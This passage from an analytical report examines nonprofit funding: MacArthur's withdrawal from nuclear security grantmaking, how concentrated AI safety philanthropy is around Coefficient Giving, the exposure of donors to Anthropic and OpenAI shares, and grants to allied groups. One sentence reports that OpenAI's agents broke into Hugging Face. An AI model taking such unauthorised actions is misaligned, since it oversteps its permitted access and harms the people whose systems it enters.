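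These reasons explain MacArthur's decision to give up the goal better than its decision to leave the field. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, found it puzzling that the board didn't choose a more achievable nuclear goal. In the association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, he argued that MacArthur could have moved the money to parts of its nuclear work that were producing results.

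The design of the Big Bet made that less likely. Because the program had a single goal and an end date, a review that found the goal out of reach left the staff with nothing obvious to renew, whereas a failed strategy in an open-ended nuclear program would have led to a discussion about the next one. Personnel changes may also have mattered. When the board reviewed the strategy in late 2020, the foundation's president was fairly new, and Emma Belcher, who had led the program and knew it best, had left earlier that year to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear grantmaker.

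### How much money the field lost

By one account, MacArthur estimated that it provided about 45 percent of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States. Alexandra Toma, who directed an association of peace and security funders, gave figures that imply a smaller share in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022). She estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year, of which about $15 million, or 32 percent, came from MacArthur.

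The two shares may differ because they count different things. Inside Philanthropy puts MacArthur's nuclear giving at around $20 million a year, which would be 43 percent of Toma's total. Leaving out some grants to universities or to groups abroad could also shrink the total and raise MacArthur's share.

Toma's best-known figure is much lower than either because she subtracted a newer grantmaker's expected giving. She expected a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023, which is MacArthur's $15 million minus the $10 million that Longview Philanthropy expected to give. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made a rough estimate of more than $7 million. The $5 million is a fair estimate of how much smaller the field's total income would be if Longview kept to its plan. But Longview's money helped a group that had lost a MacArthur grant only if Longview chose to fund that group.

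Total giving had also been falling before MacArthur's announcement. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a prediction market, relays these totals from a database of peace and security grants:

| Year | Grants for nuclear issues ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

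Part of the two-thirds drop between 2018 and 2021 may be due to the database's method, if it counts multi-year grants in the year of the award. Data for recent years may also have been incomplete when the figures were copied. Even so, giving fell by $50 million between 2018 and 2020, more than three times what MacArthur gave in an average year, so the foundation's exit can't explain the whole decline.

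Other funders had left the field before MacArthur. An opinion article in The Hill lists the Ford, Rockefeller, W. Alton Jones and Hewlett foundations among them and suggests that they had lost faith in gradual arms control. It also lists the Skoll Foundation, but Skoll told Inside Philanthropy in 2024 that it had no plans to change its nuclear grants.

### The last $30 million

MacArthur spent about $30 million on a final round of grants, which it called the capstone. The evaluation that it commissioned of this phase, MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), divides most of the money into four parts:

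| Purpose | Grants ($ millions) | Grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible support for the field's main organizations | 12.8 | 10 |
| Bringing in new people and organizations | 5.5 | 13 |
| Research that challenges deterrence theory | 4.3 | 5 |
| The security risks of expanding nuclear power | 3.1 | 5 |

Less than half of the $30 million went to sustaining established organizations. The foundation hoped that a more varied field would attract new donors and do better in later debates. This was reasonable, but new organizations and junior staff need years of support, and MacArthur was about to leave. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

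The ten established organizations did better. All of them tried to raise money, and nearly half had found some replacement funding by mid-2024. Most still worried that they couldn't keep working as before. These ten were the groups MacArthur considered most important, so their results are weak evidence of how the dozens of other organizations it had funded since 2014 fared.

Two smaller groups published how much they stood to lose. The Arms Control Association was getting $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation got $335,000, or 28 percent of its budget of about $1.2 million. In *‘A big blow’*, its director, Tierney (2021), asked supporters for money "with considerable urgency." In 2024 he told Inside Philanthropy that the center was very stable and would adjust. Both groups were still publishing in 2026, as was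 Ploughshares, whose *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) is an appeal for donations. These sources don't show how many staff the groups lost.

### The replacement funders

In April 2025 a group of funders announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York, by then the field's largest private funder, organized it and promised up to $4 million over two years, according to its announcement, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). The other founding members were Longview, Founders Pledge, the foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor.

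Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that the consortium will spend its money over two years. That would be about $5.1 million a year, roughly a third of what MacArthur gave. Its members might have spent some of that on nuclear issues anyway, since Carnegie and Longview were already in the field.

Nearly 500 applicants responded to the first call for proposals. In January 2026 the consortium chose 12 of them and awarded $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). All 12 awards are for specific projects, such as modeling escalation in space or estimating the size of China's nuclear program, whereas MacArthur had often given general support. A think tank with several other donors can use a project grant easily, but a small group that lost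 its operating support may have nobody free to write the proposal.

The consortium planned a second call for spring 2026 and has added a Swedish foundation as a partner. Meanwhile, raising money elsewhere has become harder for American nonprofits in general. The 380 nonprofit leaders surveyed for the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *New Study Finds Nonprofits Face Existential Crisis Due to Trump Administration's Attacks* (2026) reported more difficulty getting funds from both government and foundations.

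The world also became more dangerous in these years. Russia invaded Ukraine a year after MacArthur's announcement, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It would be unfair to blame MacArthur's exit for either event. But if the field keeps shrinking, governments will have fewer outside experts to call on when they want to negotiate again.

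### Foundations that plan to close

A spend-down foundation plans to give away all its money and close. Its grantees usually know this years ahead. The decision to close usually follows the donor's wishes, so it doesn't imply that the grantees' work has failed.

The John M. Olin Foundation, built on a chemical and ammunition fortune, closed in 2005 after giving away about $370 million, mostly to promote conservative ideas. Olin, who died in 1982, wanted his trustees to spend the money within a generation so that later trustees couldn't use it against his views. The foundation funded law and economics programs at leading universities and was an early supporter of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. The society became more influential after the foundation closed, and President Trump relied on people close to it when he chose judges. *The Public Interest*,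 a policy quarterly close to the foundation, also published its last issue in 2005, but its founding editor, Irving Kristol, was 85 by then, so money may not have been the main reason it ended.

The Beldon Fund was a smaller foundation that supported environmental work. In the late 1990s John Hunting, an heir to the Steelcase office furniture fortune, decided to spend the fund's roughly $100 million over about ten years. Much of the money went to strengthening environmental groups in a few politically important states. These groups had a decade's notice, but Beldon closed in 2009, just after a stock market crash had shrunk the endowments of the foundations most likely to replace it.

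Atlantic Philanthropies decided in 2002 to spend everything and made its last grants in 2016. It gave about $8 billion, including over $600 million to endow fellowships that would outlast the foundation. Its advocacy grantees, including the 501(c)(4) groups that worked on immigration, had no such endowment. Health Care for America Now, the coalition Atlantic had mostly funded, closed around the end of 2013. The Affordable Care Act, which it had campaigned for, had already passed, so its closure was more like Freedom to Marry's planned one than a result of Atlantic's exit. The coalition revived in 2017, when Republicans tried to repeal the law.

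Comparing these cases with MacArthur's can make planned closure look safer than it is. Olin put much of its money into universities, which rarely close, and into a society that could help its members' careers. Nuclear arms control had a shrinking public audience and few other donors. Histories of spend-down foundations also tend to come from people who worked for or admired them, and groups that survived are easier to find and interview. A fair test would be to check which of a foundation's grantees from its last five years still existed five years later, and how many staff they had.

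A foundation that is spending down its capital can give more each year than one that spends only its investment income, so its grantees may hire more people than any later funder will pay for.

### One year's notice or three

Suppose the law center in the lead-pipe coalition has a budget of $2 million, of which a foundation provides $900,000, or 45 percent. It has $300,000 in reserve and twelve staff, who cost about $125,000 each. The foundation will stop paying after the third year. Once the center knows this, it can find $150,000 a year from new donors, after the cost of fundraising, and add another $150,000 each year until it has replaced the grant. It keeps its spending at $2 million. The table compares what happens if the foundation tells it three years ahead or only one (in thousands of dollars):

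| Year | Foundation's grant | New money, three years' notice | Surplus or gap | New money, one year's notice | Surplus or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 150 | +150 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 900 | 300 | +300 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 900 | 450 | +450 | 150 | +150 |
| 4 | 0 | 600 | −300 | 300 | −600 |
| 5 | 0 | 750 | −150 | 450 | −450 |
| 6 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 600 | −300 |
| 7 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 750 | −150 |

The foundation pays the same amount whether it gives three years' notice or one. With three years' notice, the center saves $900,000 before the grant ends, which covers its later gaps of $450,000, so nobody has to lose a job. With one year's notice, it has $450,000 in reserve when the grant ends and faces gaps of $1.5 million. It must then cut $1.05 million over four years, or about two of its twelve jobs on average.

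These results depend on the new donors, though. If they give half as much, the center falls $375,000 short in the fourth year with one year's notice, or in the fifth year with three, so the longer notice only delays the first layoffs. If no new donors appear, the center eventually has to cut $900,000 a year, or about seven jobs. New donors may also restrict their grants, which would make it harder to save the surplus. A funder that collapses, as FTX did, gives no notice.

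Tapering saves the foundation money but removes much of the center's cushion. If the foundation gives three years' notice but pays $900,000, then $600,000, then $300,000, the center ends up $150,000 short even with the faster fundraising.

### How to leave

A foundation should put its expected end date in the first grant letter, along with what would make it leave early. MacArthur's own staff drew this lesson and recommended having a concrete plan for the end from the start. The Hewlett Foundation's nuclear security program, on which it spent $24.7 million between 2008 and 2014, had already offered the same lesson. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) notes that Hewlett intended the program to be temporary but set no exit date when it began. The letter should also state whether missing the goal would end the program or only the strategy.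 If the lead-pipe bill fails, for example, the foundation might promise to consider one other plan before it leaves.

A foundation leaving a field should tell all its grantees in writing, on the same day, three years before its last payment. The notice should give the amount and date of each remaining grant, because a director can't plan a budget without them, however early the notice comes. MacArthur emailed its nuclear grantees in February 2021, but in July Tierney still didn't know whether his center would get a final grant.

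The search for successors should start at the same time, because the departing funder often knows the groups better than any other potential funder does. *How MacArthur Wound Down Its Funding in Mexico After 36 Years* reports that the foundation told other funders which organizations and fields would have gaps and introduced those funders to its grantees. MacArthur also ran eight months of training for its human rights grantees and gave $10 million over five years to Acento, an organization it had helped create to continue the work. A new organization like Acento can keep local knowledge together, but it will need another funder when the five years end.

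A foundation should keep its grants at full size for as long as it can afford to, and taper them only late, if at all. Its final grants should be general support that the group may save. In the example, the law center needs at least $450,000 in reserve on the day the grant ends if fundraising goes well, and $600,000 for the first year alone if it goes half as well. A foundation can also offer a final grant that matches new donations. Chang and colleagues report that one nuclear group used its multi-year award to win matching funds from an individual, and another proposed to use its final award to endow a fellowship. A foundation shouldn't use its last grants to start new groups unless somebody has agreed to pay for them afterward.

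Some groups probably shouldn't continue. Toma describes funders who keep a favorite organization on "philanthropic life-support," giving it enough to survive but too little to do its work well. If the pediatricians' network in the lead-pipe coalition never attracted members, the foundation could pay for six months of salary and a merger with the rural clinics.

The shared coordinator is the position most likely to disappear when a foundation leaves, because each member would rather let the others pay. If the position costs $100,000 a year and the coalition has ten groups, the foundation could ask them to cover a quarter of that in the first year of the wind-down, half in the second and three quarters in the third. Each group's share would rise from $2,500 to $5,000 and then $7,500. If they refuse, the foundation will at least learn before it leaves that the coalition may not last.

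Two years after a foundation's last payment, somebody should check which groups still exist, how many people they employ and whether they still meet. The foundation should set aside money for this before it leaves the field. Such a check would have been useful for the tobacco coalitions.

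## How concentrated AI safety funding is and what follows for its coalitions

MacArthur provided between a third and a half of private funding for nuclear security when it decided to leave the field. AI safety depends even more heavily on one grantmaker. In Manifund's table of funders, Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72 percent of the money in 2025, and the forecasts in the November 1 version imply about 54 percent for 2026.

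Coefficient grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It has given away about $7 billion and is on track to give $2 billion this year, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it funds. Tuna says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025, roughly a fifth of what Coefficient gave to all causes.

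### Measuring the concentration

Economists often use the Herfindahl index to measure how concentrated a market is. For funders, the index is the sum of the squares of each one's percentage share of the money. A field with one funder scores 10,000, and a field with ten equal funders scores 1,000. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

The index for 2025 is about 5,400. Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72.2 percent of the $566 million in the table, which accounts for 5,218 points. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises rich donors on their grants, gave $60 million and accounts for 112. The other six funders with figures for that year add fewer than 80 points combined. For 2026, Manifund expects 13 funders to give about $1.85 billion, and the index based on its estimates is about 3,300.

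Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would be just as concentrated. Here are the results, with three variations that change one uncertain figure at a time:

| Calculation | Coefficient's share | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | 72% | 5,400 | 1.8 |
| 2025, counting only Coefficient's main AI fund | 67% | 4,800 | 2.1 |
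| 2026, as forecast | 54% | 3,300 | 3.0 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 4,200 | 2.4 |
| 2026, if Coefficient gives $600 million to AI safety | 41% | 2,300 | 4.3 |

The field is highly concentrated in every row, but how much it is improving depends on rough forecasts. Manifund lists Coefficient at $1 billion for 2026 because Coefficient is allocating that much to catastrophic risks, which include more than AI. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of this year's $2 billion is for GiveWell's global health charities. The other half must also cover animal welfare and scientific research, so AI safety probably won't receive $1 billion this year. By November 1, the grants in Coefficient's public database and three large grants missing from it totaled about $527 million.

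The table lists $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation hasn't published a list of its AI grants, and its program also covers biosecurity and young people. Forecasts can also be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend at most $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million.

Some money appears in the table twice. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, makes grants and also receives a large one from Coefficient. Moskovitz is funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and part of the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer fund. Counting his contributions to the two funds as Coefficient's would raise its share by only about two percentage points.

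The table's omission of political donations, government programs and most general foundations matters more. Manifund's larger database tracks more than 800 funders, but adding many small funders would barely change the index. Some of the missing support isn't cash. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, but advocacy groups can't use that to cover expenses such as rent.

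### When one organization makes most of the decisions

A grantmaker this large can hold back an area of work just by being slow. Tuna regrets that Coefficient identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 and then waited for more research before acting. Another funder of similar size might have started sooner.

AI safety also has fewer independent judgments than the number of funders suggests. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety program. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer and also supports Asterisk. Both publications cover AI philanthropy and disclose this funding. Some overlap is inevitable because few people know the field well, but an applicant who hears the same objection from three funders may mistake it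 for three independent opinions.

A single donor can still fund people who disagree with each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund split its twelve recommenders into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks this year. It expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the track ultimately recommended $31 million, more than double the Main Track's total. The donors probably wouldn't have chosen that result in advance.

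### Grantees that no one else could fund

The Herfindahl index describes the field as a whole, but each group needs to know who could replace its largest grant. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. That was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees that year. Coefficient has since described a grant to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years.

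If Coefficient stopped funding Redwood, few other funders could replace it. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, makes grants of up to $15 million. Longview might be able to provide the money, but would have to persuade its donors. The OpenAI Foundation has the money, but Redwood helped investigate OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Redwood would look much less independent if OpenAI's largest nonprofit shareholder paid its salaries.

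Small groups have more options, since BlueDot decides on grants of up to $20,000 in about five days and several other funds make grants of that size. Larger groups can protect themselves by finding several funders early. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's supporters. How well this protects FAR.AI depends on how much each funder gives, since a group with five funders is still in trouble if it loses one that provides 80 percent of its budget.

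A coalition could ask each member what share of its budget comes from its largest funder, and whether any other funder has ever made a grant that large. It should worry most about its coordinator and any member whose research the others rely on.

### When the donors' fortunes rise and fall together

Much of the new money that AI safety groups expect would come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 percent a year, they would give $37 billion, though most of it would probably go to causes other than AI safety. The political theorist Rob Reich says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that even wealthy people have tended to give only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, they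 would give $4 billion to $6 billion a year.

These donors would make the field look less concentrated without making it much safer from a crash. Suppose a law center has four equal donors, each with a 10 percent chance of stopping in a given year. If their reasons for stopping are unrelated, the chance of losing all four in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If all four hold shares in the same company and would stop only if it crashed, the chance is 1 in 10. The Herfindahl index is 2,500 in both cases.

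Some existing funders also have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the organization now called Macroscopic all invested in its first large funding round in 2021. Grantmakers they fund or run made about 85 percent of the listed gifts in 2025. That share overstates how much the funding depends on Anthropic, because most of Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook and some of these investors may have sold or donated their shares. But Facebook's parent company also spends heavily on AI, so a broad fall in AI stocks could still hurt funding.

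Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares fell below the offer price on November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They hit a low of $73.85 the next day and closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market report, attributes the dip mostly to a general fall in technology stocks.

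The seven co-founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). At that price, their pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth would be worth about $120 billion. Between the November 25 low and the November 30 close, the pledge's paper value rose by roughly $47 billion, almost seven times what Coefficient has given away in its history.

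Little of this is cash so far. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, for about $1.9 billion before tax. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that they can't freely sell the rest for up to a year, while other employees could sell up to 10 percent of their shares from the first day. More shares can be sold in stages from December 15, with the largest batch due by May 17, 2027. OpenAI has postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it hoped. The cut lowers the likely value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

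The Next Web points out that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for checking AI companies just as the checks became more necessary. A struggling company might well spend less on safety, though a crash could also slow AI development and leave less to check.

Donors with AI shares also have a stake in the companies their grantees examine. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Anthropic's revised safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a senior employee noted that his colleagues could become major donors to such reviewers. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. This policy makes it a more credible critic but gives it fewer funders to turn to if one withdraws.

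Grantmakers have started to address this. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says it has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It planned to move about $100 million in 2026, or 5 percent of the listed total. In October 2026, Coefficient said it would by default donate its equity from any investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

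Anthropic's founders could reduce both problems by selling some shares as soon as they can and using the proceeds to endow a few watchdogs with investments other than Anthropic stock. An endowment of $700 million that paid out 5 percent a year would provide $35 million, about what Redwood receives now. The endowment would take less than 1 percent of the founders' pledge, valued at the offer price. It would let a watchdog ignore its donors but also everyone else, so the watchdog would need a board that the donors don't choose.

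### Two earlier shocks

AI safety groups have already lost one large donor. In February 2022, the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund, which within a few months committed more than $130 million to work on AI, pandemics and related causes. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees, including Effective Ventures, had to return money they had received.

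The field survived, probably in part because Moskovitz's fortune didn't depend on cryptocurrency. But losing a big second funder left the remaining groups more dependent on the first. A second funder whose money also came from Facebook shares would have made the field look less concentrated too, but might have helped little if those shares had crashed.

Money from Anthropic should be safer to accept than money from FTX. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. A group could therefore keep what it had received, but it could still lose next year's grant after hiring staff who would be paid from it.

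Good Ventures caused a smaller shock in 2024, when it stopped funding several areas that made up less than 5 percent of its giving. These included wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have interests of their own. Its donors had decided to narrow what they supported, not run out of money. A group in one of those areas could lose nearly all its funding even though the change was minor for Good Ventures. Digital minds had some other funding available, since Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare and Longview has raised a private fund for the subject, but it isn't clear how much of the loss this covered.

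Some people in the field believe that Good Ventures also became less willing to fund policy groups on the political right. That would directly narrow a coalition, but it is hard to confirm because a funder can turn down conservative groups one at a time without announcing a policy. Whether or not this happened in 2024, a conservative group should look for a second funder early.

### Is research rich and lobbying poor?

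Some advocates complain that AI safety research has plenty of money while groups that lobby for laws are short of it. The largest grants support the first claim. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 also suggests some reluctance to fund policy work. Its outgoing managers said the fund closed partly because of friction within their institution over grants to individuals, companies and "policy-adjacent work".

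Holly Elmore, who runs the protest and lobbying group PauseAI US, says Coefficient won't fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests." A rejected applicant isn't a reliable source on a funder's motives, and Coefficient could simply doubt the group's strategy. Whatever the reason, one of the groups that wants the strictest limits on AI companies can't count on funding from the field's largest grantmaker.

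But not all researchers are well funded. This summer a new program, grantmaking.ai, split $1 million among 33 AI safety projects chosen from 581 applications, and a fund for research on keeping AI systems correctable chose eight of more than 100 applicants. Lobbying and election groups also get money that Manifund's table leaves out. Anthropic's donation to Public First Action was about five times what Manifund expects from the Transformative AI Fund this year. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than that year's income, to candidates and other political work on AI safety.

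Groups that lobby for stricter AI laws probably have less money than research organizations, and much less than opponents such as Leading the Future. This doesn't show whether another dollar would do more good in lobbying than in research. To find out, a funder could ask both kinds of group what they would do with twice their budget and compare the answers.

### One large funder or several?

Having several large funders would give applicants a second chance and protect the field if one funder had a scandal or changed its mind. Funders could also specialize, since the staff and procedures that suit a $100 million grant are far too slow for a $100,000 one, and some donors can pay for lobbying that a foundation can't.

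One objection is that coordination takes effort. Funders have to find out who else is supporting a group, or two of them may pay for the same work. Joint decisions can also go badly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's administrators admitted that its first round with two main donors caused "confusion and uncertainty," delays and complaints from evaluators. Some of these problems are avoidable. Lightcone Commons, for example, imports applications from other funders so that groups don't have to write them twice.

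Experienced grantmakers are also scarce. The funders in Manifund's table have about 140 staff working on AI safety, more than half of them at Coefficient. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people for a program that may give away $250 million this year. In July it hired the head of AI safety at Schmidt Sciences, which had not named a successor by November. New funders may at first mostly hire grantmakers from existing ones.

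The most serious objection to having more funders is that at least one is more likely to back a harmful project by mistake. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of making that mistake, the project's chance of getting money is 10 percent with one funder and 41 percent with five who decide independently. But having more funders also helps good projects that look odd. If each funder has a 30 percent chance of recognizing such a project's value, its chance of getting money rises from 30 percent with one funder to 83 percent with five.

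Having more funders is therefore most useful where mistakes do little damage, as with a grant to a parents' group that turns out to have no members, and more dangerous where one grant can hurt everybody, as with a campaign that turns a political party against the whole cause. Funders could agree to consult each other before making grants that carry this wider risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has set up a panel of nine outside organizations that can comment on disputed grants but not veto them. It also lets about 40 people approve small grants quickly on their own.

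Three to five large funders with unrelated fortunes would probably be better for AI safety than one funder of the same total size. They should consult each other on the riskiest grants and decide separately on the rest. A new funder would help much less if it hired from the same small circle and held the same shares as the existing ones.

### Reich's democratic objection and Berger's reply

Having more funders doesn't answer the objection that rich people have too much influence over public decisions. In a July 2026 discussion published by Asterisk, Reich called big philanthropy "the direction of private assets toward public influence" and said this power deserves scrutiny, however generous the donor. He would let foundations pay for long-term experiments, as long as voters or legislators then decide whether to adopt the results. He thinks the danger grows as a donor moves closer to changing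 public policy.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replied that a large donation is much like a small one, since both donors are trying to act on their idea of a better world. He thought Reich was asking people to justify too much to the public. He also argued that democracies neglect people who can't vote in them, such as children abroad who need a malaria vaccine or people who would move to a city if it had more housing.

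Reich answered that donors may act on their personal convictions but aren't entitled to tax subsidies and legal protection for doing so. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who saw a documentary about a school curriculum and decided to try it out in the United States, something hardly anyone else could pay to do.

Berger's argument works better for vaccines than for AI laws. A foundation can reasonably speak up for future generations and people in other countries, who can't vote on American AI policy. But many of the people an AI law would affect are American workers, parents and patients who can vote, and many of them already belong to organizations that could disagree with a funder.

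Still, Reich told the same audience that donors who want to give quickly and well without hiring a big staff should consider large grantmakers like Coefficient. If Anthropic's new millionaires take that advice, the money may be spent better, but Coefficient will make even more of the field's decisions. Berger, though, expects new donors to defer to existing organizations well under half the time.

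A coalition can meet part of Reich's objection by letting its members decide what to ask for and giving its funders no vote. Legislators would still have to decide whether to pass what the coalition proposes. But if every member depends on the same grantmaker, they may ask for what that grantmaker wants even though it has no vote.

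## Whether AI safety funders should pay for allies outside the field

An AI safety foundation that wants stricter laws can limit its grants to groups that focus on severe risks from AI. It can also pay unions, faith groups, parents' organizations, creative workers or conservative groups for joint projects on those risks. Or it can give these groups money for AI work of their own choosing, and accept that some of it will go to issues such as copyright or workplace surveillance.

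### What funders already pay for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to prevent extreme risks from AI and other technologies, has mostly chosen joint projects. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes a 2025 program of up to $5 million, with grants of $100,000 to $500,000. The 14 projects it lists include one that mobilizes trade unions in Germany and Greece, one called "Building Parent Power for AI Safety," and others that involve Buddhists, creative workers and young people. Some of the money went to campaigns that were already about powerful AI.

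FLI told applicants that it was unlikely to fund general support or projects that dismissed the dangers of uncontrollable AI. A project could last three years, but FLI committed only the first year's money and made the rest depend on satisfactory progress. A parents' group funded on these terms has a reason to avoid annoying FLI as the first year ends.

Much more money may come from Humanity AI, an alliance of ten general foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years. Its members are Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar, Packard and Siegel. Like the marriage funders, they contribute to a pooled fund and also make their own grants, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

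The first pooled grants came to $8 million. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organizations, including the AI Now Institute and the Council on Foreign Relations, and $3 million for a project that will hold community discussions in libraries. None of the ten is a union, a church or a parents' group. MacArthur's own first grants under the plan also went mainly to universities, research institutes and think tanks.

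The alliance's next round comes closer to paying for allies' own work. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers $10 million in grants of $75,000 to $1 million for projects led by people AI affects, such as workers, artists, students and teachers. Applicants must still propose a project, but they set its goals. Applications closed on October 21, 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation gives unrestricted money to community groups. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. These grants are for groups that want to explore using AI in social services, the arts and local news, so they do little to build support for AI laws. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving invited proposals this year for $10 million to $30 million of work on health and incomes in a world changed by advanced AI. That call covers policy,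 but it wasn't meant to build a coalition either.

### Votes and credibility that experts lack

FLI argues for outreach mainly because it believes many legislators understand the risks of advanced AI but feel little pressure to act, since they don't think voters care much. Like a researcher, a teachers' union can explain a risk to a senator, but it can also tell her that its members in her state are worried. FLI calls the existing debate "something of a closed shop" of technology executives, policymakers and think tanks.

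The Future of Life Institute's own polling suggests that the public is receptive. In February 2026, 69 percent of the 1,004 likely voters it surveyed wanted to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until it is proven safe. But the institute's *New Poll* (2026) explains that the survey offered pairs of opposing statements. People forced to choose may agree with one statement without caring enough to change their vote. Unions and churches could help because they can get members to call a legislator or attend a hearing.

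Allies can also help a cause outlast a change of government or the loss of a funder. FLI said it would prioritize bipartisanship, and a cause with defenders in both parties depends less on the result of any one election. A union that has adopted an AI policy at its convention can use dues to pay a staff member to work on it, even if Anthropic's share price falls. This works only if the members want the policy enough to keep paying for it.

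The best evidence of common ground is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI organized. Its signers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Parents RISE! and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They want companies to be legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and investigators to be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. They also want highly autonomous systems to be independently reviewed before development, and chatbots to be tested for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts.

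The allies didn't obviously dilute FLI's demands. The declaration calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe, in nearly the same words as a statement FLI published in October 2025. But it has 33 principles, which also cover monopolies, personal data and family bonds. If a legislature is willing to pass only a few of them, the signers may disagree about which to prioritize.

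### Were the signers paid?

*“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes several drafting workshops and a final meeting in New Orleans that January. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a news article reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, reports that about 90 people attended without knowing beforehand who else was coming. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) therefore chose the guests, though they could argue about the text.

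At least four of the organizations that signed had received FLI grants or hosted work that it funded:

- The Institute for Family Studies received $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI," according to the Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026).
- Organized Intelligence, a faith-informed initiative in Utah, appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*.
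- The Economic Security Project and the educational arm of the Young People's Alliance received money from the outreach program. Granted AI, a grant-search site, gives their names.

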